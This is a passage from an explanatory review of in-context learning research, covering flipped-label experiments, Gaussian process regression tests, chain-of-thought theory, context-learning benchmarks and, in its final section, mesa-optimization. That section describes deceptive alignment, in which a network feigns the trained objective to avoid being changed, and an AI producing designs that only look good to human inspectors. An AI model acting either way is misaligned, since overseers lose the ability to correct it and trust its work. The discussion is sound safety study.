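MetaICL depended least on correct labels, losing at most 0.9 points. It is a version of GPT-2 trained further with an in-context objective, on prompts made of examples from many real data sets. The small models in the regression experiments have the same kind of objective but depend entirely on the outputs in the prompt, probably because their tasks are different. A film review followed by "positive" identifies the task even if the label is wrong, whereas the inputs of a regression prompt contain no information about the weight vector. Min and colleagues suspect that MetaICL's training led it to use the simplest clues available. So the in-context objective favors learning from examples only if the training tasks allow no easier method, such as memorization, which is easier for networks below the task-diversity threshold.

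The result provides little evidence about unfamiliar tasks, because a model trained on text has already seen many examples of sentiment and paraphrase. Min and colleagues themselves expect that performance on synthetic tasks may depend more on correct labels. Their own data sets included exceptions, such as a set of financial news on which random labels lowered GPT-J's score by almost 14 points. Random labels are also weak evidence for any alternative rule, so a learner with a strong prior would be right to treat them as noise.

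### Flipped labels

Labels that are consistently wrong point to a different rule. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023) swapped the labels in every example, so that good reviews were labelled "negative" and bad ones "positive". It scored answers against the correct labels, so a model that followed the examples should score far below 50%.

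With 16 examples per class, flipping the labels reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 90.3% to 22.5%. A model that reversed all its answers would have scored 9.7%. The largest version of Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, also largely followed the flipped labels. Smaller models mostly kept giving the usual answers, and the GPT-3 models dropped to about 50% but not below. Wei and colleagues conclude that only large models can override what they learned in training, which would reconcile their results with those of Min and colleagues.

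A Bayesian learner would need few examples to switch to reversed labels. Suppose it initially considers the reversed task a million times less likely than the normal one and expects 10% of labels to be wrong. Each flipped example is then nine times as probable under the reversed task, so seven of them outweigh the prior. Each two-class prompt given to the GPT-3 models contained 32 flipped examples, and the models still did not reverse their answers. Either their prior against reversed labels was much stronger than this, or they did not update on the examples as a Bayesian learner would.

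Later open models had the same difficulty. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal ones, even with as many examples as fit in the context. A conventional learning algorithm would do equally well with both, because the names of the classes don't affect how it learns.

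Instruction tuning made models less likely to reverse their answers. The Flan-PaLM models, which are instruction-tuned versions of PaLM, never scored below chance, while an ordinary PaLM model scored as low as 31%. But instruction tuning helped when the labels were the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", where the smallest Flan-PaLM model beat the PaLM model of the same size by 9.6 points.

Neither test requires a model to learn a new function. To follow flipped labels, a model can judge the sentiment as usual and then output the opposite label, so it has to learn only one bit from the prompt. When the labels are "foo" and "bar", it has to learn which word stands for which sentiment. Both tests show that large models use the pairing of inputs and labels, but the ability to judge a review's sentiment still comes from training.

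In a third experiment by Wei and colleagues, the models had no such help. The inputs were lists of 16 random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, and the label depended on whether their weighted sum was above a threshold. The largest version of Codex, a language model for code, was right in about 69% of cases after 32 examples. The smaller versions reached at most 59%. With only 100 test cases, guessing would reach 59% about one time in 22, so it is unclear whether the smaller versions learned anything. The largest version clearly did learn, though not very well.

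### Functions drawn from Gaussian processes

Linear classification is one of several synthetic problems that researchers have given to language models. Bhattamishra and colleagues (2023) used Boolean functions, which turn a string of zeros and ones into a yes or no. Vacareanu and colleagues (2024) used regression. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 and Claude 3 outperformed some standard statistical methods on certain non-linear problems in that regression study. The 2026 study itself comes closest to the small-model experiments, because the best possible predictor is known in both.

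They drew their functions from Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the outputs at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its kernel gives the covariance between two outputs whose inputs lie a distance $\delta$ apart. Akata and colleagues used two kernels, each with a length scale $\ell$ of 1 or 8:

$$k_{\text{rough}}(\delta) = \sigma_f^2\, e^{-\delta/\ell}, \qquad k_{\text{smooth}}(\delta) = \sigma_f^2\, e^{-\delta^2/(2\ell)}$$

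The first, the Matérn ½ kernel, produces jagged functions. The second, the squared exponential, produces very smooth ones. A longer length scale means that outputs remain similar over a greater distance. If the outputs contain noise of variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$, the best prediction for a new input is

$$\hat y = k_*^\top\,(K + \sigma_\epsilon^2 I)^{-1}\,y$$

where $K$ holds the covariances between the examples' function values, $k_*$ their covariances with the value at the new input, and $y$ the observed outputs. Like ridge regression in the linear case, this is the posterior mean.

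For each kernel and length scale, the researchers drew 200 functions of one to four variables. The inputs were random numbers between 0 and 29, and each prompt contained up to 49 examples written as text. They tested Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight, and told them to reply with only their estimate.

Akata and colleagues report that the models' errors generally came close to those of Gaussian process regression as the number of examples grew. The errors stayed well below those expected from a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the output of the closest example. Errors fell faster for smoother functions. The 14-billion-parameter model did noticeably better than the 8-billion one, but the 32-billion model did not improve on it. The researchers take this as a sign that performance grows with the logarithm of model size, although three sizes are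 too few to show this. The two larger models may also have been near the lowest possible error.

### Is nearest neighbour a fair opponent?

Beating nearest neighbour means little if an even simpler rule also beats it. Akata and colleagues report a variance of 0.001 for both the functions and the noise, so half of the variation in the outputs is noise. Nearest neighbour copies a single output, including its noise. Even if an example has exactly the same input as the question, the best prediction from that example alone is half its output.

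A Gaussian error with mean zero and variance $V$ has an expected absolute value of $\sqrt{2V/\pi}$. This allows a comparison between nearest neighbour and a model that ignores the examples and always answers zero. The right-hand column shows the same strategies for functions with a variance of 1.

| Strategy | Expected error if the function variance is 0.001 | Expected error if it is 1 |
|---|---|---|
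| Knowing the function exactly | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Always answering zero | 0.036 | 0.80 |
| Copying an example with the same input | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Copying a very distant example | 0.050 | 1.13 |

With the stated variances, nearest neighbour can do no better than a model that always predicts zero. For the smoothest functions of one variable, even the best predictor's error is about 0.027 after 49 examples, only 0.009 below that of always predicting zero. A model could therefore come fairly close to the optimum and beat nearest neighbour without learning anything about the function.

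However, the functions may not have had this scale. Outputs with a total variance of 0.002 would almost all lie between −0.15 and 0.15, but Akata and colleagues' description of their fine-tuning implies that the possible outputs span a range of about 1. The processes they use to analyse the models' preferences have a function variance of 1. If the test functions also varied on that larger scale, answering zero would be a very poor strategy, and beating nearest neighbour would be real evidence of learning. Their printed formula for the nearest-neighbour error adds to the uncertainty because it omits a square root that appears in its derivation.

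The text reports no comparison with a constant answer or with the average of the examples' outputs. Either comparison would have settled whether such strategies could explain the results. The best evidence against them is that the errors fell faster for smoother functions. Always answering zero would give the same expected error for all four kinds of function and any number of examples. But part of any early improvement may come from learning the scale of the outputs, which a model can't know before it sees an example.

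Two other findings are reasons for caution. With few examples of functions with the short length scale, the models had lower error than Gaussian process regression. No method can beat the best predictor on average, so either this was chance or the researchers' Gaussian process regression was not optimal. They also found no noticeable difference in performance between functions of one variable and functions of four, which they consider impressive. With 49 examples, the nearest one is about 0.3 away from a new input in one dimension and about 7 away in four. A model that used the examples should therefore have done worse in four dimensions, while one that mostly answered near zero would not have.

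Other models did worse than Qwen3. The Gemma 3 models did fairly well, but of the Llama models only the 70-billion-parameter one occasionally beat nearest neighbour. The Mistral models did very badly, and the 24B model seemed much worse than the 7B model. If the stated variances are right, these Llama and Mistral models would have done better by always answering zero.

### A preference for rough functions?

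A language model that learns functions must have some prior over them, as the small models do. To find this prior, Akata and colleagues gave Gaussian processes with different kernels the same examples as the language models, then calculated how probable the models' answers were under each kernel. For functions of one variable, the answers were most probable under the rough Matérn ½ kernel and least probable under the smooth one, whichever of the two had generated the function. The researchers take this as a bias towards rough functions, whereas humans seem to expect smooth ones.

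They also point out a flaw in this measure. A rough kernel makes less certain predictions, so it gives more probability to answers far from the predicted value. Suppose both kernels predict 0, the smooth one with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the rough one with 0.2. If the model answers 0.1, the probability density is 1.1 under the smooth kernel and 1.8 under the rough one. When the researchers replaced the language model with a Gaussian process that used the smooth kernel, its answers were also more probable under the rough kernel.

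They tried to correct for this by adding the same extra variance to every kernel's predictions. After the correction, the answers were more probable under the smoother kernels in some cases. A bias toward shorter length scales remained, so the models may be biased toward functions that change quickly, but the claim that they are biased toward jagged functions is doubtful. For functions of three and four variables, the answers were most probable under the smooth kernel even without the correction.

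Fine-tuning gives clearer evidence that the prior depends on training. Akata and colleagues trained a small set of added weights in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on smooth functions with the long length scale. They used both supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on the right outputs, and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for a small error. On new functions, the model's error moved closer to that of Gaussian process regression. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's answers tended to become less probable when the test functions were rough. The small models' prior also comes from the functions they were trained on.

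### Models that write before they answer

Tests on synthetic functions seem to have covered models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and later Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, but not the frontier models of 2026. Results from frontier models would be harder to compare with those from small models, because a frontier model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and some can run code.

A small model has to compute its prediction in one forward pass. With 12 layers, it can improve its estimate only 12 times, or somewhat more if a layer can do several steps. A language model makes another pass through all its layers for each token it writes, and it can use the text it has already written as a record of intermediate results. For linear regression, a model that can run code can instead copy the numbers into a program and get the exact least-squares solution. A correct answer would then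 be no evidence of how its layers process examples.

Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, extend the small-model theory to written reasoning. Their model is a single layer of linear attention that predicts the hidden weight vector of a regression task instead of an output. It writes its estimate into the prompt, reads the prompt again and writes an improved estimate:

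$$\hat w_{t+1} = \hat w_t - \frac{d}{N}\,A\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat w_t^\top x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, $N$ the number of examples and $A$ a matrix that the layer learned in training. The factor $d/N$ appears because the inputs have a variance of $1/d$. This is the preconditioned gradient descent that Ahn and colleagues derived for one layer, except that the steps take place in the text instead of in successive layers. During training, the layer learns to get as close to the right weights as it can in one step. This leaves open what happens when it repeats that step many times.

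After $t$ steps, the remaining error is

$$w - \hat w_t = \Big(I - \frac{d}{N}A\,X^\top X\Big)^t\, w$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs. The same matrix multiplies the error at each step. If $A$ suits the task, the error shrinks, but if the layer had too few training tasks to learn a good $A$, some part of the error can grow with every step. For a while the estimate may improve, and then it gets worse.

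Takanami and Pehlevan calculate where the change occurs when the numbers of dimensions, examples and training tasks are all large. Let $\alpha$ be the number of examples per dimension. Without noise, and with more examples than dimensions, their formula for the critical number of training tasks per dimension simplifies to

$$\tau_c = 1 + \frac{\alpha+3}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}$$

The table below gives calculated values for a few cases in 50 dimensions, the size used in the experiments. The first row uses the formula for prompts with fewer examples than dimensions.

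| Examples in the prompt | Training tasks needed | Effect of many steps with more tasks than this |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 300 | The error levels off at half its initial size or somewhat above |
| 60 | 925 | The error falls to zero |
| 100 | 175 | The error falls to zero |
| 200 | about 80 | The error falls to zero |

With 25 examples, the prompt contains no information about half of the weight vector, so no amount of reasoning can recover that half. With 60 examples, the prompt contains just enough information to determine the task, and a small flaw in $A$ is enough to make repeated steps diverge. The layer therefore needs more training tasks for prompts of 60 examples than for prompts of 25. Below the critical number of training tasks, there is a best number of steps, which grows as the number of tasks approaches the critical value.

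Each step also reduces the error more when the prompt contains more examples. With unlimited training tasks and no noise, the squared error eventually shrinks by about 11% per step with 100 examples and by about 36% with 200.

The critical number resembles the task-diversity threshold, but it marks the point at which repeating a learned step becomes safe. The layer does not store individual tasks above or below that point. Like the earlier solvable models, the theory also cannot separate the number of tasks from the amount of data.

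Takanami and Pehlevan found the same pattern when they trained all the weights of a linear-attention model and of a softmax model, though the error fell more slowly with softmax. They did not test language models, and they acknowledge that reasoning in language models is more varied than repeated corrections to a weight vector. For example, a language model can propose a rule, test it on the examples and discard it. But the theory gives one reason why longer reasoning can make an answer worse even when the test tasks are exactly the same kind as the training tasks.

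### Learning rules from long documents

Recent tests of frontier models use documents instead of lists of examples. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 documents with information that models are unlikely to have learned in training, such as the laws of a fictional country, the syntax of an invented programming language or measurements from an experiment. Experts wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on these documents. Without the document, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so recognizing a familiar task hardly helps.

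Ten models, all writing out their reasoning, solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%. Its score fell only to 21.2% when the researchers reduced its reasoning.

The scores are low partly because of the grading. Each task has 16.6 yes-or-no criteria on average, and an answer counts only if it meets all of them. A model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each criterion would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. Some criteria concern format, and depending on the model, 33% to 46% of the failures involved format errors. More than half involved ignoring something in the document, and at least 60% involved misusing it.

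Dou and colleagues also claim that models are worse at finding a rule in data than at applying a rule they have read, but their results do not show that finding the rule is the main difficulty. Models averaged 11.8% in the category that requires them to infer laws or work within a simulation. Tasks based on observational records and simulations lowered that average. On tasks based on experimental data, GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 26.9%, both above their overall scores. The category also had longer documents than the others, and every model whose scores the researchers broke down by length did worse on longer inputs.

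CL-bench mostly tests whether models can follow stated rules. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced the requirements for a correct answer back to the task or the document, and found that 71.6% were stated outright and only 2.0% were conveyed through examples. A model could do well on such a benchmark and still be poor at learning a function from input-output pairs, or the reverse.

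Scores have risen only slightly since the benchmark appeared. *Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, September 2026) reported 27.6% for Hy4-preview and 27.0% for Kimi K3. The comparison includes no OpenAI or Anthropic models, so it doesn't show how the strongest models of 2026 perform.

Their main experiment tested whether training can improve this ability. They took 3,515 public documents and had a language model change names and figures, renumber the sections and reorder the lists, so that memorized facts would no longer be correct. They generated questions and kept only those that a model could answer much better with the document than without it. Fine-tuning on about 9,600 such questions raised the score of a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion weights from 13.7% to 22.8%, and reinforcement learning raised it further to 24.6%. Qwen3.8, the model with 2.4 trillion weights that wrote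 the answers for the fine-tuning, scored slightly lower, at 23.9%.

Filtering the questions also raised the score, from 17.8% to 19.2%, in a comparison of models trained on 3,000 questions each, with a different model as teacher. This fits the pattern in small models, which learn from their context when training gives them no other way to get the answer. After fine-tuning, the 35-billion-parameter model's score on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge without documents, fell from 20.9% to 18.7%.

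## What the results imply for AI safety

A language model that learns a rule from its prompt may do something its developers never tested. Safety researchers also care how the learning works, because a network that runs its own optimization process might pursue an objective that nobody chose. The experiments on small models are relevant to this concern and might also help forecast what a model can learn from a prompt. They also offer a research subject for AI systems with no knowledge of people.

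### Mesa-optimization

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Training is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches through possible weights for those with a low loss. If the trained network is also an optimizer, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer. The objective of the network's own search is the mesa-objective, and the loss or reward used in training is the base objective.

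The definition concerns a system's internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but its designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do so.

Training selects a network for its results on the training data, so the mesa-objective can differ from the base objective as long as both lead to the same results there. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns a reward for reaching the door of a maze. If every door in training is red, an agent that seeks red things does equally well. In a maze with a blue door and other red objects, it might skilfully navigate to a red object instead of the door. They call the problem of matching the mesa-objective to the base objective the inner alignment problem. The case that worries them most is deceptive alignment, in which a network acts as if it shared the base objective only because training would otherwise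 change it.

They expect mesa-optimizers mainly where tasks are diverse. In their simplified model, training has $P$ bits of optimization to spend on $N$ different situations, where one bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Enabling the network to do $x$ bits of optimization itself costs $f(x)$, and training divides the rest among the situations. Each situation then benefits from

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

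bits. Suppose one more bit of inner optimization costs 1,000 bits of training. With 10 situations, training could have spent 100 bits on each instead, which is better. With 10,000 situations, it could have spent only 0.1 bits on each, so inner optimization pays.

The task-diversity threshold broadly fits this argument, because networks trained on enough tasks stop memorizing and learn a general procedure. But a general procedure need not be a search. The Markov chain networks learned to count transitions, which doesn't involve comparing candidates.

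### From regression to sequence prediction

In their first paper, von Oswald and colleagues claim that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers" and discover learning algorithms solely by being trained to predict correctly. They restrict the findings to small transformers and simple regression problems, and trained the networks with the in-context objective. Hubinger and colleagues had predicted that producing a mesa-optimizer with 2019 technology would probably require an artificial set-up designed for the purpose, and the regression experiments are close to that.

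The follow-up by von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, moves closer to the training of language models. The networks predict the next item in a sequence, and the sequence isn't divided into inputs and outputs. In the simplest case, each item is a vector that follows from the one before it,

$$s_{t+1} = W s_t + \text{noise}$$

where $W$ is a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. Every sequence has a new $W$, so the network can't succeed by memorizing one. The researchers hypothesize that it fits a matrix $\Phi$ to the transitions so far by lowering

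$$L_t(\Phi) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\|s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'}\|^2$$

and then predicts $\Phi s_t$. This is the regression problem again, except that each item serves first as an output and then as an input.

A single layer of linear attention, given the current and previous items in one token, learned to take almost exactly one gradient step on $L_t$. Ordinary transformers with seven softmax layers received one item per token, so they had to combine neighbouring items themselves. After training, a linear probe could recover the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output. Copying the previous item into the current position is also the first half of the induction head mechanism.

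Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether the softmax matters in the later layers by replacing one attention layer at a time with linear attention trained to imitate it. Replacing any layer after the first did little harm when the items had enough dimensions. The first layer, which does the copying, could not be replaced in this way.

The seven-layer networks predicted about as well as seven steps of an algorithm the researchers derived. Most of its steps improve an approximation to the inverse matrix in the ridge regression formula, and a single gradient step then gives the solution. The match is more convincing because the researchers tuned the algorithm for accuracy, not for similarity to the networks. Probes also recovered the algorithm's intermediate values more accurately from deeper layers, but such probes can't show that the networks use these values.

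Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues hypothesized, in a workshop version of *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, that the strong performance of transformers in general comes from an architectural bias towards mesa-optimization. The full paper calls the networks a "concrete toy model" of mesa-optimization and says that more work is needed outside this controlled setting. The sequences in that setting consist of continuous numbers and lack the deep hierarchical structure of language.

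### Do these networks fit the definition?

Gradient descent on $\Phi$ searches through possible matrices, just as training searches through possible weights. The more directly a network computes the least-squares solution, the less it searches. A network that evaluated the ridge regression formula would make the same predictions as one that searched for the minimum, but by the bottle-cap argument it would not be an optimizer. Nobody has established which procedure deep networks use, even in regression, so we don't know whether they meet the search part of the definition.

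The requirement of an explicit objective is harder to meet, because the small networks' weights fix the squared error as the objective. In the construction for linear attention, the layer computes the gradient of the squared error but never the squared error itself, so nothing in the network represents the objective separately.

One could relax the definition of an optimizer to include any procedure that reliably lowers some function, but a very loose definition would include almost everything, since for any system one can invent an objective that its behaviour maximizes. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which perfectly meets the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. They also concede that no general and precise definition of an optimizer exists.

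The objective also concerns only the examples in the prompt, which the network's outputs cannot change. The network searches for a description of those examples, whereas an agent in a maze searches for actions that change where it ends up. Calling both mesa-optimizers hides this difference, which is the most important one for safety.

### Evidence about optimizers and about goals

Hubinger and colleagues wrote mostly about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its actions, and expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. If a gradient step counts as optimization, however, the sequence experiments show that a small network can acquire an optimizer just by training to predict the next item.

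The results also bear on what Hubinger and colleagues call reachability. Training improves a network in small steps, so it may never find an algorithm that is useless until most of its parts are in place. Gradient descent in a forward pass avoids this problem to some extent, because a single step already lowers the loss and each further layer can add another step. A planner that needs a model of the world, a list of possible actions and a way to compare their results might be much harder to reach. The experiments therefore make inner optimization more plausible in general, but they don't show that training would readily produce such a planner.

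We can learn much less about goals from these results. When the small networks fail on unfamiliar prompts, they usually also do badly on their inner objective. With the examples $2 \to 4$ and $4 \to 8$, for instance, the single attention layer overshot and raised the sum of squared errors from 80 to 720. This is a failure of competence, unlike that of the agent that seeks red things, which competently pursues the wrong goal.

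A result in the follow-up paper comes closer to the maze example. Von Oswald and colleagues gave networks trained on sequences a regression prompt, in which inputs and outputs alternate. The networks learned from the examples, but less well than they could have, because they treated every neighbouring pair as a transition. In the prompt 1, 2, 3, 6, 5, the examples are $1 \to 2$ and $3 \to 6$, and the right answer for the input 5 is 10. A least-squares fit to all neighbouring pairs also includes $2 \to 3$ and $6 \to 5$, so it gives a weight of $56/50 = 1.12$ and predicts 5.6.

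A longer prompt doesn't remove this error. In the experiment, the inputs were independent standard Gaussian vectors and the outputs were $Wx$. On average, the false pairs add nothing to the sum of products of inputs and outputs, but they double the sum of squared inputs. As the prompt grows, the fit to all pairs therefore approaches $W/2$ instead of $W$.

Here the network competently optimizes an inner objective that suited the training sequences but is wrong for the new prompt. The mismatch is harmless and easy to repair, since training a single separator token, placed between the examples, improved the predictions considerably. The case shows how an objective learned in one setting can carry over to another where it doesn't fit, although this objective only concerns fitting numbers.

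Small models could be used to study such mismatches more deliberately. If the training data contain no noise, the true rule minimizes both the squared and the absolute error, so training doesn't determine which of the two a network will minimize. A prompt with an outlier would show which one it does. For example, if the input 1 appears three times with the outputs 2, 2 and 8, the squared error is lowest for a weight of 4 and the absolute error for a weight of 2. Researchers could then vary the architecture or the training data and see which objective the network acquires. To study the kind of goals that worry safety researchers, they would also need tasks in which the network's outputs affect what happens next.

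### Forecasting what a model will learn from its prompt

Developers can't test a model before release on every task that a user might teach it in a prompt. A theory of in-context learning could help if it predicted which unfamiliar tasks the model would learn, and from how many examples.

Such predictions are partly possible for small models. Once von Oswald and colleagues had identified the inner objective, they could use it to explain why networks trained on sequences could also learn regression, and why they did so imperfectly. A least-squares fit to neighbouring items gave a similar error curve, including a brief rise in error after the first examples that also occurs in language models. The networks could also learn a second regression task after the first in the same prompt, which the researchers describe as expected given the algorithm they had found. But the researchers were explaining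 results they already had, and a safety forecast would have to be made before the test.

For a language model, researchers would first have to find out which tasks its training text contains and how common they are, which requires a way to decide what counts as one task. They would also have to measure the model's prior. If the model were Bayesian, the task's prior probability and the strength of the evidence from each example would determine how many examples the model needs. Researchers could estimate both quantities on some tasks and predict the number of examples needed for others. The experiments with flipped labels suggest that models may not update this way.

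Researchers also need to measure the effect of model size, since experiments on small models have given conflicting results on whether larger networks memorize more or generalize sooner. The forecasts would then have to be more accurate on new tasks than a simple alternative, such as extrapolating from the scores of smaller models in the same family.

Wrongly predicting that a model cannot learn a dangerous task would be worse than wrongly predicting that it can. Small networks learn only a narrow range of tasks, which could lead researchers to make the worse mistake, because a language model that writes out its reasoning or runs code may solve a task that its layers could not solve in one forward pass.

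### Research without models of people

The regression and Markov chain experiments use no human text, so an AI system that had learned nothing about people could in principle run them.

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant explain why one might want an AI system without human models, meaning models of what people prefer or approve of, or of how they think and behave. Their first concern is that human models make people's checks on a system's work less independent. Suppose an AI system designs a city's transit network and people inspect the design. If the system knows nothing about people, a design that looks good probably is good. But if it has a model of human approval, it may have found a design that merely looks good. They compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the material.

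Kumar and Garrabrant worry that a system with accurate models of people is close to one that can manipulate them, so a bug could do more damage. Because people pursue goals, a system that models them may also be more likely to develop parts that pursue goals themselves, though Kumar and Garrabrant think this adds only a small amount of risk. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network able to reason about human optimization could reuse the same machinery to optimize. The sequence experiments suggest that avoiding models of people would provide only limited safety, since networks trained only on random dynamics still acquired something like an optimizer.

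Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is hard to find useful work for an AI system that does not model humans. Studying in-context learning in small networks is a candidate because people can state the problem and check the results without relying on their impression of a report. They could ask the system for a short program that reproduces a trained network's predictions, then test the program on new prompts. Von Oswald and colleagues did something similar by hand when they described each head of a deep linear-attention network with 16 numbers instead of 3,200. People could also ask the system to work out how Garg and colleagues' transformer learns decision trees.

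The separation would be imperfect. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them, and the same is true of programming languages and the transformer architecture. A language model could not serve as the research AI, because its training text is full of information about people. Developers would have to build a different kind of system, perhaps one trained only on generated data, and it might be much less capable.

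The larger difficulty is checking the results on language models. To find out whether a circuit from a small network also exists in a language model, the research AI would need that model's activations and probably samples of its training text. To recognize that an attention head identifies the mood of a film review, it would need some information about moods and reviews. A language model is also a model of people, since it has learned to predict what they write. Giving the research AI access to one would therefore supply the information that its developers had kept out.

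People could do this last step themselves. The research AI would deliver a test, such as a formula for how a small change to one example should affect the answer, and people would apply it to a language model without reporting the result back. This preserves the separation for one round, but research rarely succeeds that quickly. If the test failed, the AI would need to know how it failed to improve it, and each report would contain some information about human language. Even if people withheld the details and only rejected or revised the system when its proposals looked wrong, they would gradually select for proposals that look right to them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than the pressure on a system that models its judges directly, but they don't claim that it disappears.
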